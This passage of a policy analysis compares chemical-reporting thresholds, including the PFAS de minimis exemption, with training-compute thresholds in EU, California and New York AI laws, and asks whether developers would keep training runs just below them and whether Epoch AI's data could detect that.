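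These studies test the releases that plants reported, but the TRI's cutoff depends on how much of a chemical they used. The studies give analysts a reason to distrust some of the figures on the register, but they don't show that plants falsified their chemical use to stay off it. A digit test would also be of little help at a cutoff. Even if plants on both sides of 10,000 pounds had to report their use, bunching would produce too many figures that begin with 9, whether the plants had really cut back or only claimed to.

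### PFAS in low concentrations

Firms could lawfully leave many of the industrial chemicals known as PFAS off the register, even in amounts above the 100-pound cutoff. Until 2024, a firm that imported, processed or otherwise used a mixture could ignore any PFAS that made up less than 1% of it, or less than 0.1% if it was a carcinogen. This "de minimis" exemption depended only on concentration, so it had no upper limit in pounds.

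EPA's *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2023), the rule that ended the exemption, gives the example of a facility that uses 100,000 pounds of a product containing 0.5% of a listed PFAS. The facility uses 500 pounds of the chemical, five times the cutoff, but could count it as zero.

This facility is hard to place among the four cases. If it had always bought the same product, it did nothing to avoid the rule, and the exemption itself reduced the running variable to zero while PFAS use stayed the same. If it had changed its product to qualify for the exemption, it would be a clear case of lawful avoidance. For example, 100,000 pounds of a product with 1.2% PFAS contains 1,200 pounds of PFAS, all of which counts toward the cutoff. If the facility switched to 150,000 pounds of a product with 0.8% PFAS, it would use the same 1,200 pounds, but none of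 it would count.

A company could also have used the exemption unknowingly, because a similar exemption meant suppliers did not have to tell customers about PFAS below the same concentrations. EPA points out that a company could buy 100,000 pounds of a product with 0.9% PFAS without knowing that it contained 900 pounds of PFAS.

Few facilities reported PFAS. EPA received 89 reports from 38 facilities for 2020, the first year, although the list included 172 PFAS. It received 87 reports from 42 facilities for 2021. The law firm Kelley Drye counts 92 PFAS forms for 2021, out of 75,890 forms for all chemicals.

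Most of the PFAS reports came from manufacturers and waste disposal facilities. The exemption mostly did not apply to manufacturing, so EPA took this as a sign that most users and processors had relied on it. That inference is reasonable, but some users that did not report may have had less than 100 pounds of any one PFAS, and others may have failed to file required reports.

EPA's rule classified the listed PFAS as "chemicals of special concern", starting with the 2024 reporting year. Facilities must now count them at any concentration and can no longer use the short form, which omits release figures and had made up about a tenth of PFAS filings. Suppliers must also disclose them at any concentration. EPA expected 623 to 2,015 additional reports a year, or 7 to 23 times the 2021 total. Its cost estimates work out to about $5,300 per additional report in the first year and $2,500 in later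 years.

The number of new reports should roughly indicate how many users the exemption had covered, but not how many of them had known about it, because EPA changed the rules for users and suppliers together. PFAS reporting was also growing before the change, so part of any later increase might have happened anyway. According to EPA, 61 facilities filed 168 forms for 2023, the last year of the exemption, nearly twice the number for 2021.

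EPA (2025) published preliminary data for 2024 on August 5, 2025, without a summary or trend analysis. A search in late 2026 found no published count of the PFAS reports, so it isn't clear whether EPA's forecast was right.

The stricter treatment was still in place in February 2026, when EPA added a 206th PFAS to the register as a chemical of special concern with a 100-pound cutoff (Borst, 2026, *EPA adds 'forever chemical' to reporting requirements*).

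EPA has also considered changing the 100-pound cutoff, but it says in *Addition of Certain PFAS to the TRI* that as of December 2024 it did not have enough data to justify a change. It expects to reconsider after July 2029, when it will have five years of reports without the exemption. EPA adds that continued limited reporting may indicate that the cutoff should be lower. But reports would also be scarce if firms had stopped using PFAS or if many users still didn't know the rule, and a lower cutoff would do little in either case.

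Firms can still stay below the cutoff by spreading their use over several chemicals. A plant that uses 90 pounds each of 12 similar PFAS uses 1,080 pounds in total and reports nothing. In October 2024 EPA proposed to group over 100 PFAS into 15 categories and apply a single 100-pound cutoff to the total in each category. EPA wrote that this would stop facilities from avoiding reporting when they use similar PFAS in amounts that are each below the cutoff. Its website still described the plan as a proposal in February 2026.

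### What a spike below the cutoff can mean

A clear surplus of plants just below a cutoff can mean very different things. In the earlier invented example, 30 more plants than expected used 10,000 pounds of solvent or slightly less. Suppose those 30 would otherwise have used amounts spread evenly between 10,000 and 11,500 pounds, and that two-thirds of the solvent evaporates.

The spike would be the same height under three different explanations. If the 30 plants really cut their use to 10,000 pounds, they use about 22,500 pounds less in total and release 15,000 pounds less, so the rule has reduced pollution. If they moved the extra work to other sites, total releases are unchanged and the plants have gamed the rule. They might also have been at 10,000 pounds all along, perhaps because their solvent comes in containers that add up to that amount, in which case the rule has had no effect on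 them.

The outcome is mixed even if every plant made a real reduction. Together, the 30 plants still release about 200,000 pounds a year that no longer appears on the register, about 13 times as much pollution as they prevented. That is a poor result for a program meant to inform the public, though a similar response to an accident-prevention rule might be welcome if the smaller quantities were safer.

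The lack of a spike below the threshold doesn't prove that firms are complying. Plants that don't know about the rule have no reason to change their chemical use, and if a plant hides its use by not filing, that use doesn't appear in the data.

Regulators also need to know the cause before choosing a remedy. Inspections and fines can deter concealment, but they can't stop a firm from lawfully dividing its chemicals between sites or products. To prevent that, EPA has to change what counts toward the cutoff, as it did for PFAS mixtures. If most violators are small plants that don't know the rule, as in Minnesota, telling them about it may bring in more reports than raising fines.

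## Would AI developers stop short of compute thresholds?

AI laws set their cutoffs in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centers, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

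### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that amount, or of learning that the model will pass it. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025, regardless of the developer's revenue. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

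California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains such a model or starts a run intended to be that large. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates.

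Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize its risk assessments for each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of these models.

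New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and amended on March 27, 2026, will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, less time than California does, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

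President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the American threshold. It required companies to notify the federal government of training runs above 10^26 operations, share safety test results, and describe how they protected the model from theft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
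| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |

Illinois has passed a similar law, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has not passed an equivalent, but a draft bill written by the AI company Anthropic would set a federal threshold at 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

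### What the argument assumes

The chemical programs suggest that developers will plan training runs just below these thresholds. That prediction depends on five premises:

1. Crossing the threshold adds a fixed cost.
2. Developers can foresee how much compute a run will take, and can choose the amount.
3. Stopping short costs a developer less than complying.
4. No other rule imposes the same duties on a model below the threshold.
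5. Regulators cannot easily check the count.

The last premise matters for developers that might understate their compute. Lawful bunching doesn't require it, because a developer that actually trains with less compute has nothing to hide.

### The cost of crossing

Like the chemical reporting thresholds, the compute thresholds are notches. How large the jump in cost is depends on the developer.

A startup with $50 million in revenue would avoid few burdens by keeping a model under 10^26 operations instead of training it with 1.1 × 10^26. Above the threshold, California requires a transparency report that gives the startup's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Most developers already publish nearly all of this in the model card that accompanies a release, and the law accepts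 a model card in place of a separate report. The startup must also be ready to report incidents, but the law's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers, so the startup would not face it.

A company with more than $500 million in revenue would save more by staying below the compute threshold, but mainly before it crosses for the first time. Crossing requires one framework for all its frontier models and one internal channel for employees to report dangers anonymously. After that, each additional frontier model requires a transparency report and a set of risk assessments. Marx found a similar pattern among charities, which bunched below the cutoff as they grew toward it but showed no tendency to return below it after crossing.

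Some companies had also taken on much of this cost before the law required it. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already published risk frameworks voluntarily. In California, then, the developers with the strongest reason to stop short are probably the few large companies that have never trained a model above 10^26 and have no safety program of this kind.

The three state laws overlap so much that a developer can reuse most of its compliance work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the laws amount to a de facto national standard. Complying with all three should therefore cost much less than three times as much as complying with one.

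The cost may rise, however. Illinois will require third-party audits from 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York has given its financial regulator broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

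California may go further than either. A state report in November 2026 recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature applied those standards regardless of compute, crossing the existing 10^26 threshold would add less to a developer's costs than if the legislature imposed the new duties only above that threshold.

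### Planning a run to a number

Developers control their compute much better than most chemical users control their annual use. A plant's solvent use depends on customers' orders, and its manager may not know the total until December. The compute for a training run depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data. The developer chooses both in advance, and has to reserve the chips in advance too. The EU Act's preamble cites this advance planning to explain why developers can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

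California's definition of a frontier developer relies on companies planning their compute in advance, since it covers anyone who starts a training run intending to use enough to cross the threshold. A company that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is covered from the start of training.

Compute used outside the main training run also counts toward the thresholds. California and New York include the compute a developer uses for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. The EU's preamble includes compute for activities meant to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic training data.

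A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would therefore need to leave some room. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main run, and about 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. A developer allowing for 14% could use no more than about 8.8 × 10^25 operations in the main run. Those figures are from 2024, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, so a cautious developer would now leave more room. Different developers would leave different margins, so their training runs would cluster less tightly than farms do at 2,499 hogs.

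### What a smaller run gives up

A developer that trains with less compute gets a weaker model. Researchers measure this with the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss falls predictably as compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. As an illustration, suppose that

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute. The exponent is close to one that OpenAI researchers estimated for language models in 2020. The formula leaves out the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, which comes from the unpredictability of language itself.

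If a developer cuts a training run's compute by 5%, the loss rises by about 0.3% (0.95^(−0.05) ≈ 1.003). If it cuts the compute to a third, the loss rises by about 5.6%. Heim and Koessler report that the compute in leading training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. Because percentages of loss are hard to interpret, the table's last column shows how long growth at that rate would take to make up each cut.

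| Planned run (operations) | Cut needed to reach 10^26 | Increase in loss | Equivalent delay at fourfold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 × 10^26 | 5% | 0.3% | 2 weeks |
| 1.25 × 10^26 | 20% | 1.1% | 2 months |
| 2 × 10^26 | 50% | 3.5% | 6 months |
| 3 × 10^26 | 67% | 5.6% | 9.5 months |
| 10^27 | 90% | 12.2% | 20 months |

A company might accept a model two weeks behind to avoid new legal duties, but it would hardly accept one 20 months behind, because customers could switch to a competitor's better model. Bunching is therefore plausible for runs that developers would have planned slightly above a threshold, but not for runs far above it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so the table's last row applies to them.

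The higher the cost of compliance, the larger the training runs that developers have an incentive to shrink to below the threshold. Training costs are easier to estimate than compliance costs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated them at 2024 prices in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed that a developer rents NVIDIA's H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at 40% of their peak speed. The developer would then pay about $6.9 million for 10^25 operations and $69 million for 10^26. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for totals of about $10 million and $104 million.

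A search in late 2026 found no published estimate of what it costs a developer to comply with either the EU Act or California's SB 53. The penalties in these laws don't show that cost, because they apply to violations. A hypothetical compliance cost of $3 million would add 29% to the compute bill for a run at the EU threshold (10^25) but only 3% at California's (10^26). The EU also requires more of small developers than California does, so the incentive to stop short is probably stronger at the EU threshold.

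The ratio should also grow over time. As chips improve, 10^25 operations will cost less, while the cost of evaluating a model and writing reports may not fall.

But a developer that trims its run gives up only the compute above the threshold, so the cost of compliance should be compared with the profit lost by trimming, not with the total training bill. Suppose each 1% increase in the model's loss reduces the developer's profit by $10 million, net of compute savings. To avoid $3 million in compliance costs, the developer would accept an increase of up to 0.3%. Under the scaling law above, the largest planned run worth trimming is the threshold multiplied by (1 + x)^20, where x is the acceptable increase in loss. With x at 0.3%, that is 6% above the threshold. If compliance cost $10 million, x would be 1% and the largest run worth trimming would be 22% above the threshold.

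The range therefore widens quickly as compliance costs rise. Ozaltun and colleagues estimated a range of about 24% for air permits, and an AI developer would have to accept about a 1% increase in loss for the range to be that wide.

Few runs would fall in such a range. If developers' planned runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^26 to 10^27, about 2.5% of them would be less than 6% above the threshold, and about 9% would be less than 22% above it. Out of 40 planned runs, one would be worth trimming in the first case and three or four in the second.

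### Other ways to regulate a model below the threshold

In Europe, a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could still face the extra duties. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

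When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act. These include the model's training compute, number of parameters, size and quality of training data, kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer of a designated model has the same duties as the developer of a model above the threshold, and must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

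A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can also contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model is an exception. The Commission may reject the argument, but it gives a developer with a harmless model just above the threshold an alternative to reducing its training compute.

The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold weakens the incentive to stop short most for models just under it. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is practically as capable as one trained with 1.01 × 10^25, so the Commission could easily find them equivalent if it looked. In the invented example, a developer that expected a 50% chance of designation would save only $1.5 million on average by stopping short. It would then be worth trimming only runs planned at up to 3% above the threshold, rather than up to 6%.

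Much depends on whether the Commission uses its power to designate models below the threshold. EPA's general duty clause also applies below the threshold, but people who advise facilities say many still found it worthwhile to stay under it. Designation imposes the full set of duties, which the clause does not. But it requires a separate decision for each model, and short-staffed officials may concentrate on the largest ones.

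California has no such power. *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), from the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lists changes the bill's sponsors made to satisfy opponents. The sponsors excluded models below the compute threshold, removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

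The California Department of Technology must review the definitions and recommend any changes to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Only the legislature can adopt the changes, so a developer planning a training run for next spring can be fairly sure where the threshold will be. In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold itself by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

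The European threshold also gives developers less reason to stay below the American one. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold but nine times the EU's. A developer that sells this model in Europe must already evaluate it, manage its risks and report serious incidents. Crossing 10^26 would add some American paperwork to an existing safety program. A developer that stays out of the European market has a stronger incentive to stay below 10^26.

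Similarly, if Congress adopted the 10^25 threshold in the draft federal bill, any bunching in the United States would probably shift from 10^26 to 10^25. Sacks opposes the draft because it would impose costs on smaller developers, which are also the most likely to plan runs near 10^25.

### Checking the count

Heim and Koessler argue that outsiders can verify training compute. Most developers rent chips from cloud companies or run them in large data centers. A cloud company can estimate a customer's compute from its records of how many chips the customer used and for how long, without seeing the model or its training data.

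A cloud company can estimate a training run's compute well enough to tell 10^27 operations from 10^26, but not 1.02 × 10^26 from 0.98 × 10^26. The number of operations depends on how efficiently the chips ran, and some rented time goes to experiments that don't count toward the final model. Developers may also differ over what to include. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists, but consider the details unimportant because compute grows fourfold a year. That is reasonable for identifying the largest models, but for a model within a few percent of the threshold, the choice of method could determine whether the law applies.

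A developer close to the threshold has a reason to choose whichever defensible method of counting compute gives the lower total, just as the contractors who scored contaminated sites in Massachusetts had a reason to choose lower scores. An analyst would then see models just below the threshold even if no developer had trained with less compute.

SB 53 gives the state little information to check whether a developer has crossed the threshold. The transparency report need not include training compute, and a developer below the threshold files nothing. The Department of Technology's annual review must consider whether someone other than the developer can verify that a definition applies, which suggests that the legislature saw this problem. SB 53 protects employees who report violations if their work involves managing the risk of serious incidents. They could alert the Attorney General if their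 employer had crossed 10^26 operations without acknowledging it.

European officials can learn more, because developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and give that documentation to the Commission on request, even for models below 10^25. Most developers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The EU could therefore compile a record of training compute on both sides of the threshold, though it would have a gap for open-source models. The federal TRI has no comparable record for chemicals.

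Training spread across several data centers is harder to check from outside, because each operator may see only its own part. The legal total still covers all the compute that goes into a model, wherever the chips are. A developer that reported only part of its compute would be concealing the rest, not lawfully avoiding the rule.

### Compute as a trigger for regulation

Even if some developers did stop short, a compute threshold might still be useful. Heim and Koessler argue for using it as a first filter, to identify models for closer examination but not to decide what their developers must do about the risks. A regulator needs a cheap test that applies before a model is released. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure risk better, but they are expensive and nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Compute is known early and rises with capability, and a compute threshold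 exempts small developers because large runs are so expensive.

They also consider compute hard to circumvent. If the design and training method stay the same, using less compute produces a less capable model, which is likely to be less dangerous. Trimming a training run would therefore be a real reduction, in the sense used for chemical plants.

For a run near the threshold, however, the reduction is tiny. A developer that cuts compute by 5% gives up about two weeks of progress and releases a model with nearly the same capabilities. The regulator may then get no information about the model, as happened when the plants in the solvent example dropped off the toxics register. A few such models would matter little if much stronger ones remained under scrutiny, since the filter is meant to catch the most capable models.

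Improvements in training methods are the more serious problem. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that they leave lawmakers without a good place to set the threshold. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If lawmakers raise it to exempt those companies, developers will soon be able to reach today's most advanced capabilities while staying below the new threshold.

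Ball's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Ball describes it as having 1.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks. The comparison exaggerates the fall in training compute, because GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each word and developers usually train small models on far more text per parameter. A model can also match another on benchmarks without being as good at everything else. Still, a large part of the decline in size reflects real progress that didn't require anyone to evade a rule.

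Heim and Koessler describe efficiency gains as gradual progress rather than circumvention. That distinction matters for judging a developer's conduct, but not for a regulator who wants to find every model with a certain capability. Efficiency gains would also affect bunching. A developer that once needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations for a product might need only 9 × 10^25 a year later, which would put its model below the threshold whether or not the developer cared about the law.

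Ball also points to OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, which give better answers when they spend more time reasoning. Compute used to answer questions doesn't count as training compute. Ball thought it likely that neither o1-preview nor o1-mini would have met the definition in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of advanced models. The bill also required that training cost more than $100 million, so that the compute needed to qualify would rise as compute got cheaper.

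The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Ball accepts that a compute threshold was a reasonable way to pick out the models that the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Both sides recognize the same pressures to raise and lower a threshold, but they disagree over whether regulators can revise it quickly enough to keep it useful. California's procedure gives some support to Ball's doubts, since a department makes an annual recommendation that the legislature need not act on. The EU's power to designate individual models is closer to what Heim and Koessler recommend.

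Bunching modestly supports Ball's side. Regulators would miss some models that developers keep just below the threshold, whereas better training methods could eventually put models as capable as today's best below it.

### A threshold based on how well a model predicts text

A measure of the model's performance would account for better training methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one such measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is another way of stating the loss, and it expresses how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Under the proposal, developers would agree on perplexity limits and would not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a social media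 post by Tenobrus, whom it lists as affiliated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Tenobrus is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that pretraining loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A developer that reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning.

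*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives an idea of how much room that would leave. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity after pretraining, scores on an index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would carry over directly, particularly because a cap would give developers a new reason to improve everything else.

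California and New York, by contrast, count the operations a developer uses for reinforcement learning toward the compute threshold, so moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning would not change the total.

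## What the record of AI training runs shows

A search in late 2026 found no published evidence that AI developers hold training runs just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. It found no bunching analysis of training compute, and no developer that said it had shrunk a run to avoid a law. The public data are too rough and sparse to reveal a cluster a few percent below a threshold, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that developers never do this.

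### How many models are above each threshold

Most of the data come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models and estimates their training compute when developers don't publish it. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which appears to date from mid-2025, has 33 entries. Epoch thinks another 22 models are below the threshold but can't rule out that some are above it.

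The first known model above 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26, far above the American threshold. President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 only a month before the release, so xAI must have done much of the training while the order still required developers to report runs above 10^26. One run proves little about whether developers will stay below a reporting threshold.

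Before the EU's duties took effect, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models (30% from 2027), and divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative number of models, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

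| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of new models above 10^25 each year is forecast to grow from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. Epoch AI had found 24 such models by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025, so the count of 33 in mid-2025 roughly matched the forecast. For 10^26, Epoch's own median forecast is about 30 models by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

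These forecasts can't be used to test for avoidance. Kumar and Manning warn that the rules may discourage companies from releasing models above the thresholds, which would make their figures too high. But the interval for 2026 runs from 51 to 119, which is too wide to reveal whether a few models were moved below the threshold. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023 and found all of them within the 90% intervals. This is a weak check because they had fitted the forecasting model to data from the same years.

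Epoch AI's database has probably also missed some of the largest training runs since Grok 4, from July 2025. In September 2026, it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also estimated that compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025.

### Models just above the EU threshold

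Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a numerical estimate of training compute. Six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, GLM-4, Aramco Metabrain and Pangu Ultra. If developers were limiting their training runs to stay under 10^25, that range should be nearly empty.

But all six models came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025, and Inflection-2 came out before lawmakers had agreed on the Act. Their developers had much less reason to avoid the threshold than developers have now, so the list gives a rough idea of the distribution without a binding rule.

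The figures are also uncertain. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Epoch raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25, the amount Inflection had reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed that model. Epoch estimated the compute for Mistral Large from the reported cost of training and a cloud company's prices.

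Estimates near 10^26 are no more certain. Epoch puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Kumar and Manning cite two models above 10^26 in April 2025. The later list also has two, Grok-3 and Opus 4, but Anthropic didn't release Opus 4 until May, so Epoch must have lowered or withdrawn its estimate for at least one of the April models.

### What a proper test would look like

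An analyst would plot the distribution of training compute on a logarithmic scale, because runs differ by factors of ten. The analyst could then use the standard bunching method to estimate how many models should lie just below and just above each threshold.

A surplus below 10^25 would be more convincing if it appeared only after the EU's AI Act, but it is hard to choose which date to use. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, it entered into force in August 2024, the duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. A developer that plans runs a year ahead might have responded at any of these points. The useful period for 10^26 is even shorter, because Grok-3 is the only model known to have reached that amount before well into 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026.

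The whole distribution also shifts upward quickly. At fivefold growth a year, or 0.7 on the log10 scale, the largest runs grow enough in a little over three weeks to go from 10% below the threshold to the threshold itself. Comparing the counts below 10^25 in 2023 and 2026 would mostly show that growth. It would be better to compare the count below 10^25 with the counts below points that have no legal meaning, such as 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, in the same years.

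The analyst should also separate developers by how much they would gain from staying below a threshold. Any surplus just below 10^25 should come from mid-sized companies selling in Europe, and any surplus just below 10^26 from large companies that have never crossed that threshold. Companies that don't offer their models in the EU could serve as a comparison group for the European threshold.

A surplus would be strong evidence of avoidance if it appeared only at the legal threshold, only after the law, and only among developers with something to gain. Epoch's data include some of the information needed to test for this. According to the field list on DataHub, which hosts a copy of the database, the records include each model's release date, the developer's country and type, upper and lower bounds on compute, and a flag for models that may exceed 10^25. They have no field for the developer's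 revenue or for whether it sells the model in Europe.

### Why the test would fail today

The errors in the compute estimates are much larger than the effect of bunching. A run 10% below a threshold is 0.05 below it on the log10 scale, while an estimate off by a factor of two is off by 0.30. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, assigns each record one of three confidence grades, and even the best grade allows an error of a factor of three in either direction.

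If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, these grades imply the following for a model whose true compute is 10% below a threshold:

| Epoch's grade | 90% interval | Interval on log10 scale | Chance the model appears above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | ±0.48 | 44% |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | ±1.0 | 47% |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | ±1.5 | 48% |

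The estimates are therefore little better than chance at showing whether such a model is above or below the threshold. A developer-reported figure can be far more accurate than the "confident" grade implies, but Epoch AI calls its estimates high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list.

When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch may infer compute from the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one of these models, Qwen-2.5 72B, Alibaba used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Test scores are a particularly poor guide to avoidance, because if a developer stayed below the threshold by training more efficiently, its model would score well and the compute estimate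 would be too high.

The number of models also limits what the record can show. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2026. In the earlier example with a compliance cost of $10 million, runs up to 22% above the EU threshold were worth trimming. Suppose every developer planning such a run trims it to just below the threshold, and there are 50 models in each factor of ten around the threshold. About four models would move. With exact compute figures, an analyst would find nine models between 0.8 × 10^25 and 10^25 instead of five, and chance alone would produce nine or more about one time in 17.

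Those four extra models would not be visible in estimates of Epoch's "confident" grade. A model has roughly a 13% chance of appearing in that range whether its true compute is 10% above the threshold or 10% below it, so moving four models from above to below would raise the expected count by only about 0.03.

Even exact compute figures would not help much in detecting bunching if few developers responded to the threshold. If every developer in the range trimmed its training run, an analyst would need about 100 models per factor of ten in compute to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If only a quarter did, the analyst would need about 1,400. Both estimates assume the analyst knows exactly what the distribution would have looked like without the law.

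Epoch AI's search method also distorts the record. To compile its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI looked for models that might exceed 10^25, starting with companies that had enough hardware and then checking leaderboards for high scores. It had less reason to estimate the compute of a model that was clearly smaller. The list may therefore miss models just below the threshold, which would hide a surplus there, much as the TRI leaves out plants that use slightly less than 10,000 pounds. This gap should widen as the largest runs move further above 10^25. Epoch AI had found at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23, but only 156 met its criteria for notable models, the set used in many of its trend analyses.

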